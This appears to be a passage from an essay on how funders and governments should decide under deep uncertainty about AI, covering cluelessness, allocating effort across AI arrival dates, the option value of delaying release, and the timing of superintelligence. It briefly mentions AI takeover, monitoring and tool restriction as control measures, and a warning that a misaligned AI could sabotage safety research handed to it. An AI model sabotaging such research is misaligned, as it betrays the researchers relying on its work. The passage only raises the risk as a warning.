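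Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a priest's story about a colleague, Johann Kühberger, who said that he had once saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. Much smaller acts can change who is born. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays both of them, and then people they meet, by a few seconds. As a result, a couple somewhere conceives a different child, and everything that child does is a consequence of the good deed.

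These effects are unlikely to cancel out. Suppose that helping the old lady has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each as large as the benefit to her and each equally likely to be good or bad. Their net effect will, on average, be about 80 times as large as that benefit, whether good or bad. The foreseeable benefit therefore gives almost no clue to whether the act will turn out for the best.

Greaves argues that this need not trouble anyone who maximises expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her at the kerb does. The two stories deserve equal probability, so they make no difference to which act has the higher expected value. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness.

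This reply relies on the principle that possibilities deserve equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. Lenman rejected that principle, which leads to contradictions when used carelessly. Someone who knows nothing about a book's cover could give it a one in two chance of being red by considering only "red" and "not red", or a one in ten chance by listing ten colours. Greaves thinks this shows that the principle needs limits, not that it is useless. Statisticians rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials.

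Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are reasons to expect one action's unforeseeable consequences to be systematically better than another's, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is paying for mosquito nets. The nets prevent children from dying of malaria, which may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the stories about the old lady, these arguments do not come in matching pairs, and neither do the arguments about the AI laboratory. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

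Greaves also points out that ordinary decisions, such as which job to take or whether to have children, can have the same structure. Most people make them without much distress. Perhaps donors and planners worry too much, or perhaps conflicting reasons are not the real source of their discomfort.

### Does cluelessness undermine the choice between causes?

Mogensen considers a donor who keeps several sets of odds, as the foundation did with its advisers' odds. Under what Mogensen calls the maximality rule, this donor prefers one action to another only if the first has the higher expected value under every set.

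The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500, so giving to it seems clearly better. But Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk of human extinction by one in 100 million is worth at least 100 million lives. On that estimate, if a donation saved one life but raised the risk of extinction by one in ten quadrillion, it would do at least as much harm as good. Nobody can rule out such a tiny effect. Mogensen therefore thinks that some reasonable probability estimates will favour Make-A-Wish, so a donor may choose either charity.

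Giving money to work aimed directly at improving the long-term future, including work on AI risk, does not clearly avoid this problem. Mogensen finds no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims and thinks we are unlikely to get any, because the results would take so long to appear.

Mogensen claims only that the maximality rule is too plausible to rule out, and is inclined to believe the usual rankings of causes are right. The rule can also let a donor refuse two bets in turn, even though accepting both would guarantee a profit, an awkward result much like the one for the tickets on Ellsberg's urn.

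### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

A planner cannot assign odds to a possibility that nobody has thought of. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) calls this problem unawareness. The term also covers possibilities that people can describe only roughly, such as "AI takes over", which could refer to futures of very different value.

DiGiovanni's argument is about people who want to do the most good overall, counting everyone affected equally, no matter how distant. It can be stated as three premises and a conclusion.

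1. Such a person has a reason to prefer one action to another only if they have grounds to expect its total consequences to be better.
2. If their picture of the consequences is too rough, they have no grounds to expect either action to be better, or to expect the two to be equal.
3. Everyone's picture of total consequences is that rough, whichever actions they compare.
4. Concern for total consequences therefore gives nobody a reason to prefer any action to any other.

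Being unable to rank two actions is different from judging them equally good. If two grants were equal, a tiny improvement to one would make it the better choice. But suppose the evidence allows the first grant's advantage over the second to be anything from −30 to +50. Improving the first grant by 1 changes the range to −29 to +51, and the planner still cannot say which grant is better.

### Four replies

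The first premise rules out judging an action by only some of its effects, but some critics would ignore the effects that nobody can weigh and prefer the action with better near-term effects. MIT's handout suggests that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. A response to Lenman, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, likewise holds that invisible high stakes do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. Chappell's *The cluelessness objection* (2023) examines whether near-term expected value can guide utilitarians even when it is small compared with what may happen later. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, a 2026 reply to DiGiovanni, recommends starting from the reasons for and against particular actions.

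The difficulty is deciding where one effect ends and another begins. Suppose a grant pays for research that makes AI easier to control, and companies respond by deciding to release AI sooner. If the planner treats the findings and the releases as separate effects, the findings count in favour of the grant and the releases are left out. If the planner treats them as a single effect of unknown sign, both are left out and the grant loses its main justification. DiGiovanni has nevertheless explored this approach in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025).

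People can also give weight to other values. Bostrom suggests imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. If the delegates for total welfare cannot reach a verdict, delegates who care most about honesty or about people alive today still can.

Another reply is to reject the second premise and act on a best guess. Everyone has to choose something, and even a 51% chance that a grant does good is enough to favour it if the possible good and harm are equally large. Greaves considers a similar view, on which a rational person settles on some probabilities and then maximises expected value as usual. But another careful person with the same evidence might say 48%, which reverses the answer, and having to choose does not make either figure more than a hunch. Defenders of best guesses can respond that the ends of a range such as −30 to +50 are hunches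 too. DiGiovanni accepts this but thinks narrowing the range to one number adds another arbitrary step.

The remaining replies are arguments that our picture of the consequences is not too rough. One is that unknown effects cancel out in expectation, because nobody knows whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni objects that discovering a new effect would destroy this balance. This objection is not decisive, because even odds on a coin toss can be right beforehand whichever way the coin lands. A better objection is that planners already have some evidence about the effects they are missing, such as the kinds of side effects earlier plans had, and this evidence need not be evenly balanced.

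Another response is to build the capacity to learn, for example by training researchers or saving money, so that wiser people can decide later. Bostrom recommends helping civilisation deliberate well, and his slides emphasise using power better rather than gaining more of it. But capacity building can backfire too. Early warnings about the dangers of AI may have encouraged people to found the companies now racing to build it. Saving money may mean missing a chance that will not return, and the people who inherit the money may use it badly.

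The third premise is most convincing for the very distant future. People can eat a sandwich without considering every way it might kill them, because they understand food and have eaten many sandwiches. Nobody has comparable knowledge of civilisations run by superintelligence. Most governments have shorter-term aims. A minister who wants to prevent deaths from AI-designed diseases over the next ten years can study how laboratories handle dangerous orders and check whether new rules change what they do. DiGiovanni's argument leaves that minister's reasons largely intact, but it seriously challenges anyone who claims to know that an AI policy will improve the next million years.

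### A working procedure

Crucial considerations can also reverse plans with a ten-year horizon, so a planner needs a way to look for them without deliberating indefinitely. The first step is to seek the strongest argument that the action does harm. The foundation could pay a critic of the proposed AI company to write that argument, explaining how the harm would happen and how large it might be. A list of minor risks would be less useful, because a planner can often reduce those without changing the decision.

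The foundation should then record what would change the sign of its decision from good to harmful, or back again.

| What to find out | Evidence for the company | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on research | It would speed up safety work much more than progress towards AGI | Most of its staff and computing power would go into more capable models |
| Conduct under pressure | Investors could not overrule a decision to stop | It would have to keep releasing models to survive |
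| Effect on competition | Rivals would be just as close together without it | It would catch up with a leader that had planned to slow down |
| Openness | Outside evaluators could publish what they found | It could withhold the most informative evidence |

Actions that nobody can undo deserve more scrutiny. Bostrom advises against acting hastily, especially in irrevocable ways. If a foundation changes its mind about a one-year fellowship, it can let the fellowship end. But a company may continue for decades under owners who do not share its founders' concerns, and a published method for training more capable AI will remain available to everyone.

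Bostrom also advises changing an estimate by less than a new argument seems to require, since a later argument may reverse the change. Suppose an argument appears to move a grant's value from 40 to −40, but about half of similar arguments have later failed. The planner should then put the grant's value at about 0, which is a good reason to delay or shrink the grant but little reason to start campaigning against it.

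Finally, the planner should decide in advance when to stop deliberating. Chess programs cannot calculate every line of play to the end of the game, so they look some number of moves ahead and then judge the position by simple features, such as which pieces each side has left. Bostrom proposes similar signposts for planners, meaning developments that are easy to recognise and probably good or bad. His tentative list counts progress on controlling AI and international cooperation as good and faster computer hardware as bad, and it puts a question mark beside economic growth.

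The foundation might allow six weeks for criticism of the AI company, and longer if the grant would be hard to reverse. If people still disagree by then about whether the grant would do more good than harm, the foundation can look for an alternative that does better on the signposts. It could pay independent institutes to do alignment research and test other companies' models. This would give the foundation less influence over how the most advanced AI is built, but it would support safety work without adding another competitor to the race.

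## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

If the foundation decides to pay independent institutes, it still has to choose between work that could help next year and work that could help in ten years. Some institutes could begin testing AI models within weeks. Others would spend years training researchers, and transformative AI might arrive before that training is finished.

When the foundation splits its budget, it should weight each possible arrival date by its probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives on that date. Probability alone isn't enough, because the same effort may do far more good if AI arrives on one date than on another.

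For work to prevent AI takeover, meaning a permanent seizure of control by AI systems, leverage is the reduction in takeover risk, r(t), multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover, v(t). Multiplying leverage by p(t), the probability that AI arrives at time t, gives w(t) = p(t) × r(t) × v(t). People often leave out v(t), but preventing a takeover does less good if a dictator then rules the world.

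Suppose a research team could cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points if AI arrives early, when few others are working on the problem, but by only 1 point if it arrives midway. Suppose too that the future is worth 1 unit after early arrival and 1.4 units after midway arrival, because institutions have had longer to prepare. The team's leverage is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 for early arrival and 1 × 1.4 = 1.4 for midway arrival. But if early arrival has a 20% chance and midway arrival has a 40% chance, multiplying leverage by probability gives weights of 0.30 and 0.56, so the team should plan mainly for midway arrival.

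The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, for early arrival to have the greater weight.

| Input | Starting value | Early arrival wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cut if AI arrives early | 1.5 points | Above 2.8 points |
| Risk cut if AI arrives midway | 1 point | Below 0.54 points |
| Value of the future after midway arrival | 1.4 | Below 0.75 |
| Chance of early arrival | 20% | Above 37% |

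Experts' estimates of the chance of early arrival differ by much more than 17 points, so two sensible teams could reach opposite answers. Elmore (2025) argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that a plan so sensitive to forecasts is probably too finicky to be worth pursuing. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development and would do much the same whatever the arrival date. A donor choosing between a testing team and a doctoral programme can't ignore timing so easily.

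### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, a leading American company probably automates AI research first, in a world much like today's, and takeoff is fast. By 2035, China may be ahead, and people will have had a decade to get used to AI. In the 2045 scenario, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower.

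MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of a future without AI takeover, on a scale from 0 for a takeover to 1 for the best achievable future. They multiplied the chances that four things go right, each assuming that the earlier ones have. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell and MacAskill's second.

| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
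| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great war, ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and bargain well with one another | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

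In the 2027 case, Taylor estimates the danger at about 24% by adding two risks. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive advantage over all rivals, and thinks a tiny group would take control in about half of those cases. The United States has an 85% chance of such an advantage, with a 22% risk that somebody uses it to stage a coup. In the 2035 case, the American coup risk falls to 10% because a slower takeoff gives institutions time to respond, but China's chance of a decisive advantage rises to 30%, and it reaches 50% in the 2045 case.

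The future is therefore worth most in the 2035 case, about 30% more than in the 2027 case on Taylor's figures and about 50% more on MacAskill's. Their estimates of how good either future would be differ by a factor of four or five, but only the ratio of the values at different dates affects where effort should go.

All the inputs are judgements, and Taylor calls several of them guesses. Both authors initially expected that the later AI arrived, the better the future would be. They now admit that they could easily have ranked the 2027 case first with a slightly different model, or if they had done the same exercise on another day. Taylor also apparently made an arithmetic slip, since the four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting it reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75% but does not change the ranking. Someone who thought Chinese leadership less harmful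 would rate the 2045 case higher.

On these estimates, a team should focus on the 2027 case only if it could cut takeover risk by at least 30% to 50% more in that case than in the 2035 case. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and officials who can start immediately meet this condition. But funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. By 2035 they could have built new organisations, and a slower takeoff might let them pay for large amounts of AI labour that people still controlled. Forethought therefore advises funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035.

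Longer timelines also give resources time to grow. The effective altruism community, a movement of donors and researchers behind much AI safety work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. But governments and other donors would probably be doing more by then too, which would leave less risk for any one group to remove.

Forethought tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future that follows if AI does not take over, for example by preventing coups, plan for later dates such as 2045, because it expects takeover risk to be lower on longer timelines. The expected value of their work is the value it would add without a takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. If that chance were 60% in an early case and 85% in a late one, the same improvement would be worth about 40% more in the late case. Forethought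 is unsure whether improvements would be easier to make by then, because today's safety researchers have close ties to the leading companies and could lose that influence if governments or Chinese firms took over AI development.

A planner who trusts Lifland and colleagues' November forecast should now give the 2027 case much more than a 20% chance. But that case left almost two years to act when the note appeared in January, and it now leaves only about one.

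### The case for slow projects

In *Broad Timelines*, also from Forethought, Toby Ord distinguishes hedging against early arrival from betting on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. Betting means acting as though AI will come early and neglecting the other possibilities. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging.

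If transformative AI arrives late, the world will have changed by then. By 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the industry, and AI may use methods that nobody has invented yet. Unemployment might have changed what voters want from governments. Ord thinks American export controls on chips may look like a mistake by then, because they will have given China an extra incentive for 13 years to build its own chip industry. People who warned that disaster was imminent may have lost credibility. Ord therefore advises against relying too heavily on today's leaders, or making claims that would discredit the whole field if transformative AI came late.

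A longer wait also gives slow projects time to succeed. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to having much effect, and puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. Institutions and research fields can grow for even longer. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

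These examples are all successes, so they show that slow projects can be worth the wait but not how often they are. The 80% also depends on Ord's forecast. Under the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord analysed, AI would more likely than not match top experts within five years. A book would then keep less than half its value, so it would have to be more than twice as good as the best quick project to be worth writing. In the July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord still thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

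Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best option about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

### The case for concentrating on early arrival

The argument for favouring early arrival predates today's short forecasts. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave three reasons for working on risks that might come early: nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will work on these risks in future. Cotton-Barratt thought AI was unlikely to arrive soon, but that people might still be doing too little to prepare for that possibility, because if it happened there would be no later chance to prepare.

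A simple model shows how much a growing field can matter. Suppose each doubling of the number of researchers reduces risk by the same amount. If 1,000 people will be working on the problem at early arrival and 5,000 at midway arrival, one extra person reduces risk five times as much in the early case. With the probabilities and values from the first example, early arrival then has a weight of 0.2 × 5 × 1 = 1, compared with 0.4 × 1 × 1.4 = 0.56 for midway arrival.

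Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, applies similar reasoning to a career. Someone can take a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree that would make their work 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036. If transformative AI is certain to arrive at the end of 2033, both choices achieve the same amount, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effect equals seven years of ordinary work.

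Levin then replaces the single date with a rough estimate of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Many of these decisions will come after AI reaches a given milestone, so their timing differs from AI's arrival. The estimate, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Up to 2036, the degree comes out ahead, scoring 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 against 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for starting work at once.

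Adding leverage reverses the result. Levin assumes that work before 2029 is three times as effective as work in 2029–2036, because fewer people are doing it and they know better which companies, politicians and methods will matter. Work after 2036 is a third as effective. The four periods' shares of the total weight become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. With leverage included, starting immediately scores 3 × 15 + 45 = 90, and the degree still scores 63.

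Levin took the multipliers from a survey on a slightly different question and admits that they may be totally wrong. But the conclusion doesn't need them to be accurate, because the degree is the worse choice whenever work before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as effective as work in the following eight years.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that switching from urgent work to slower work is easier than the reverse, because someone who finds that AI is coming late still has time to make a new plan. But a movement that needs 15 years of steady growth can't catch up if it starts in year ten.

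Whether people favour working on early or late arrival can depend on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose the chance of a good outcome, P, rises with effort along a logistic curve, an S-shape that is steepest in the middle. A little extra effort then raises P by an amount proportional to P × (1 − P). An optimist who puts P at 50% for early arrival and 90% for late arrival gets 0.25 and 0.09, which favours early arrival. If a pessimist puts P at 10% and 50% instead, the results are 0.09 and 0.25, which favours late arrival. Delaney judges the arguments for shorter timelines to be somewhat stronger overall and suggests, as a rule of thumb, acting on the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived.

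### The costs of preparing too little or too much

Governments often hear a simpler argument for planning around early arrival, that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe both outcomes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while officials improvise. If it arrives in 2050 instead, governments will have paid early for technical staff and testing facilities that are useful anyway.

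Preparing too much can also do harm. Rules written too soon may burden small firms more than large ones, discourage developers from sharing their models openly, and hold back AI that could defend against attacks. Governments may overlook these harms because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The argument for preparing also sets no limit on how much to prepare, because almost any precaution seems minor compared with a catastrophe.

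Planners therefore need to compare each measure's cost with the expected damage it would prevent. Suppose that early arrival would cause $10 billion of damage, and that either a testing facility or a strict licensing law would prevent it. If the facility costs $100 million, it is worth building when the chance of early arrival is above 1%. If the law costs $4 billion in lost innovation, it is worth passing only when that chance is above 40%.

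Sarma and colleagues also think the right timeline assumption depends on the policy. They think security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because lacking a way to test a dangerous model would be much worse than building the tests too soon. They would continue support for research and training whatever the forecast, since stopping and restarting it is expensive. They regard aggressive safety requirements as a bet on early arrival that governments should reconsider as evidence comes in.

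Developers have to make a similar choice about their own safety research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach, which keeps safety measures ready for use at short notice. They find it plausible that by 2030 AI will match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They therefore concentrate on measures that developers could quickly add to current ways of building AI. These include using AI to help people judge another AI's work, monitoring what a model does, and restricting the tools it can use. Tests for dangerous capabilities and forecasts of when models will acquire them help the company decide when each measure has to be ready.

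The approach leaves out slower foundational research that might eventually make AI much safer. It prepares DeepMind for a wide range of arrival dates, but only if AI developers continue to use broadly the present methods. Shah and colleagues accept that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if a new kind of AI replaced today's.

Foundational research might still help if transformative AI arrives before people finish it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that people could hand an incomplete research programme to AI systems, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. This makes slow research less risky, provided that the AI does the work honestly. Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could sabotage the research.

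### One person's work and a whole field's portfolio

A field should divide its people between arrival dates rather than send everyone to the one with the greatest weight, because each extra person usually adds less than the one before. Suppose again that each doubling of effort on either date brings the same gain, and that the original weights of 0.30 for early arrival and 0.56 for midway arrival apply when both receive equal effort. The field then does best by dividing its effort in proportion to those weights, with about 35% for early arrival and 65% for midway arrival.

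One person can hardly change how the field divides its effort, so they should consider what everyone else is doing. If 60% of the field is preparing for early arrival, the next person would do about 2.8 times as much good by preparing for midway arrival as for early arrival. If only 20% is, the next person should prepare for early arrival. People with the same forecast can also be right to choose differently if their skills and positions differ. Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies and officials in key posts concentrate on very early dates, and high-school students on later ones.

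The work needed depends on when transformative AI arrives. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives the example of climate change, where severe damage within ten years would probably come from unforeseen feedback effects rather than the gradual build-up of emissions. For AI, a field that prepared only for early arrival might know a lot about today's American companies but have few contacts in China, where the most advanced AI might be by 2045.

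Nobody seems to know how the AI safety field divides its effort. Ord suspects that it undervalues projects that take five years or more, whereas Levin thinks the current division may be about right. Counting projects would help, though many would count toward both early and late arrival. A team that tests models for urgent dangers, for example, also trains people who can work on other problems later. The foundation could start by asking other donors when they expect each of their grants to be useful. If most of the money is going to work meant to be useful within two years, the foundation's next grant may do more good at the institute that trains researchers, even if the foundation thinks early arrival is quite likely.

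## Acting now, waiting and keeping options open

A foundation can split its budget between preparing for the early and late arrival of transformative AI, but some decisions cannot be split. A government that controls whether a company may release a powerful AI system has to answer yes, no or not yet. If nobody could withdraw the system after release, "not yet" has the advantage of keeping both options open, which a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

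### What delay is worth

Economists first described this advantage for land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wild area or preserve it. Because development destroys the area for good, only preservation leaves both choices open. If people will later learn which use is better, preservation is worth more than its expected benefits alone. The OECD calls this extra value quasi-option value, which many economists shorten to option value. It exists only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn more.

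Suppose releasing the AI system would bring 100 units of benefit if it is safe and do 200 units of harm if it is not. The government puts the chance that it is safe at 70%. Releasing it now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10 units on average, so on a simple cost-benefit test the government should release it.

Now suppose that waiting a year reduces the payoff by 10 and has a probability q of revealing whether the system is safe. If the government finds out, it releases a safe system and blocks a dangerous one, which is worth 70 on average. If it doesn't, it releases the system anyway, which is worth 10. Waiting is therefore worth 70q + 10(1 − q) − 10 = 60q. Releasing the system now is worth 10, so waiting is better if q is above 1/6. If waiting reduces the payoff by 40 instead, q has to be above 2/3. Two ministers who agree about the danger may still disagree about whether to wait, because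 one thinks a delay would do more harm or is less likely to reveal whether the system is safe.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general rule. A planner who will learn the truth before choosing can expect E[max], the average of the best result in each possible case, while one who will learn nothing can expect max E, the highest average result of any single choice. Option value is the difference, which here is 70 − 10 = 60. It does not depend on the planner disliking risk. It is never negative, since the planner can always ignore what they learn, and it is zero if they would learn nothing by waiting.

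Option value also depends on how confident the government is to begin with.

| Chance that the system is safe | Best choice without learning | Value of that choice | Value if the truth comes out first | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Release | 85 | 95 | 10 |
| 70% | Release | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| 50% | Block | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | Block | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Learning is most valuable near the break-even point, where the chance of safety is two in three. An official who is 95% sure of safety gains nothing by giving up 10 to wait a year, even if the wait is certain to reveal the truth.

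### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. Economists disagree about whether learning about AI is also independent of developing it.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. If disaster strikes, some sectors cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after finding that they damage learning. In the model, each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, so adoption should begin slowly and speed up later.

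Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and assumes that if it is, the harm takes 20 years to appear on average. Ten years without harm lower that chance only to about 13%, and 20 years to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because delaying a rapidly growing benefit by a few years sacrifices relatively little.

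Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only by using AI. Suppose that AI brings 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods, and also does 3 units of damage in each if it is harmful. If the chance of harm is 45%, using it for one period loses 0.35 on average, but shows whether it is harmful. If the government can then withdraw a harmful AI, the second period is worth 0.55 on average, so trying the AI gains 0.2 overall. If the government can't withdraw it, the two periods together lose 0.7 on average. Gans finds that a partial rollout is sometimes best when adoption is irreversible, because it provides some information about harms while limiting the damage that can't be undone.

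Both assumptions may be right about different harms. Teachers will probably not discover how chatbots affect pupils until pupils use them, and a school that acts early can still change course. An AI takeover would also be discovered through use, but too late for anyone to respond. Being able to withdraw a system can matter more than the chance of learning. If the government in the first example could withdraw a dangerous system after losing only 20 units, immediate release would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64. Waiting a year would lose 10 units, so it could be worth at most 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60.

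Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*, which extends the adjustable limit from their earlier work to cover speed. The regulator caps how much a developer may scale up a technology in each period, because slow growth now preserves the chance to halt later. They prove that this cap, like the earlier limit, gives the regulator the best guaranteed outcome.

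Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI. They think the letter seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The second reason is stronger, because on Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, three years without harm would lower a 20% chance of harm only to about 18%.

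### When to launch superintelligence

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that the risk is known, which leaves out learning. In the simplest version of the model, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain, but a 2% chance is as bad as losing 12%, so society should switch the AI off at once.

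Even at a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should eventually stop running the AI, because as they grow richer they value their lives more highly relative to further consumption. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, they should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. Under another common assumption, in which extra consumption loses value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

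Whether the risk is 1% or 2% can thus determine whether it is best to continue for 40 years or not at all. Forecasters cannot measure the risk nearly that precisely. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a study in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of the forecasts differed by a factor of about 100. The calculations are also sensitive to errors. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses, then found a coding error and reported that pausing was best in some cases after all.

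Jones finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI would also lengthen their lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a similar idea, counting only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, but might have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. If the only choices were to launch it now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy unless the chance that it would kill everyone was above 97%. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal without treatment.

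Waiting allows more safety work, but about 170,000 people die every day. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than is lost to that year's deaths. The best delay is t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)], where p is the initial risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the bracketed quantity is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The table applies the formula to several cases.

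| Initial risk | Safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | Removes 10% a year | Removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting usually gains too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay if safety work is very slow. Very fast safety work soon achieves most of what it can, leaving little to gain from a long wait.

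An extreme case shows how much depends on Bostrom's choice of whom to count. With an initial risk of 99% and safety progress of 1% a year, people should wait about 35 years and then launch, even though the chance of killing everyone would still be 69%. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of its deaths will reject that result. Bostrom's more elaborate versions, which allow for caution about risk, usually give somewhat longer waits but the same general pattern. At the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also stresses that other important factors affect which date is best overall.

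Delay would also do less harm if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that waiting 50 years to launch might make sense if people expected ageing to slow by 90% within five years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a slowdown is, and he doubts that AI just short of human level would lower death rates quickly, because clinical trials take so long.

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they can build AGI, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Researchers would learn fastest during the pause because they could study the actual system. But developers who hurry may reach that point at about the same time, leaving none with enough of a lead to pause, so the plan needs some arrangement that will make the pause possible. Häggström would rather not hurry at all, and in *Full Speed Ahead* he calls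 the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances.

Advocates of a pause make different assumptions. The 2023 letter, which Gans quotes, asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend that time developing shared safety protocols. On this view, a pause is useful because of the work people do during it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom Bostrom criticises, want an indefinite global ban because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Their argument hardly depends on option value. If the AI system in the first example had only a 1% chance of being safe, the government should block it even if it expected to learn nothing from waiting.

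| Position | How people learn | What nobody can undo | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passes, whether or not anyone adopts AI | Adoption, in some sectors | Extra growth |
| Gans | People use AI | Adoption, in one version of the model | Benefits, and the lessons of use |
| Jones | They already know the risk | Extinction | Extra growth |
| Bostrom | Researchers do safety work and test the finished system | A failed launch | Deaths that superintelligence might prevent |
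| 2023 letter | Laboratories work together during the pause | Harm from powerful models that nobody can predict | At least six months of progress at the frontier |

### When waiting closes options

In the deploy-or-wait example, the government could wait without losing the decision to anyone else. Suppose instead that a rival country might release a similar system during the year, with the same consequences for the world. If q is one half and waiting lowers the payoff by 10, the government should wait only if the chance of a rival release is below two in three. If the rival is less careful and its system has only a 60% chance of being safe, this threshold falls to one in three. Agreements that restrain rivals therefore make waiting more valuable, even if nobody learns anything about safety from them.

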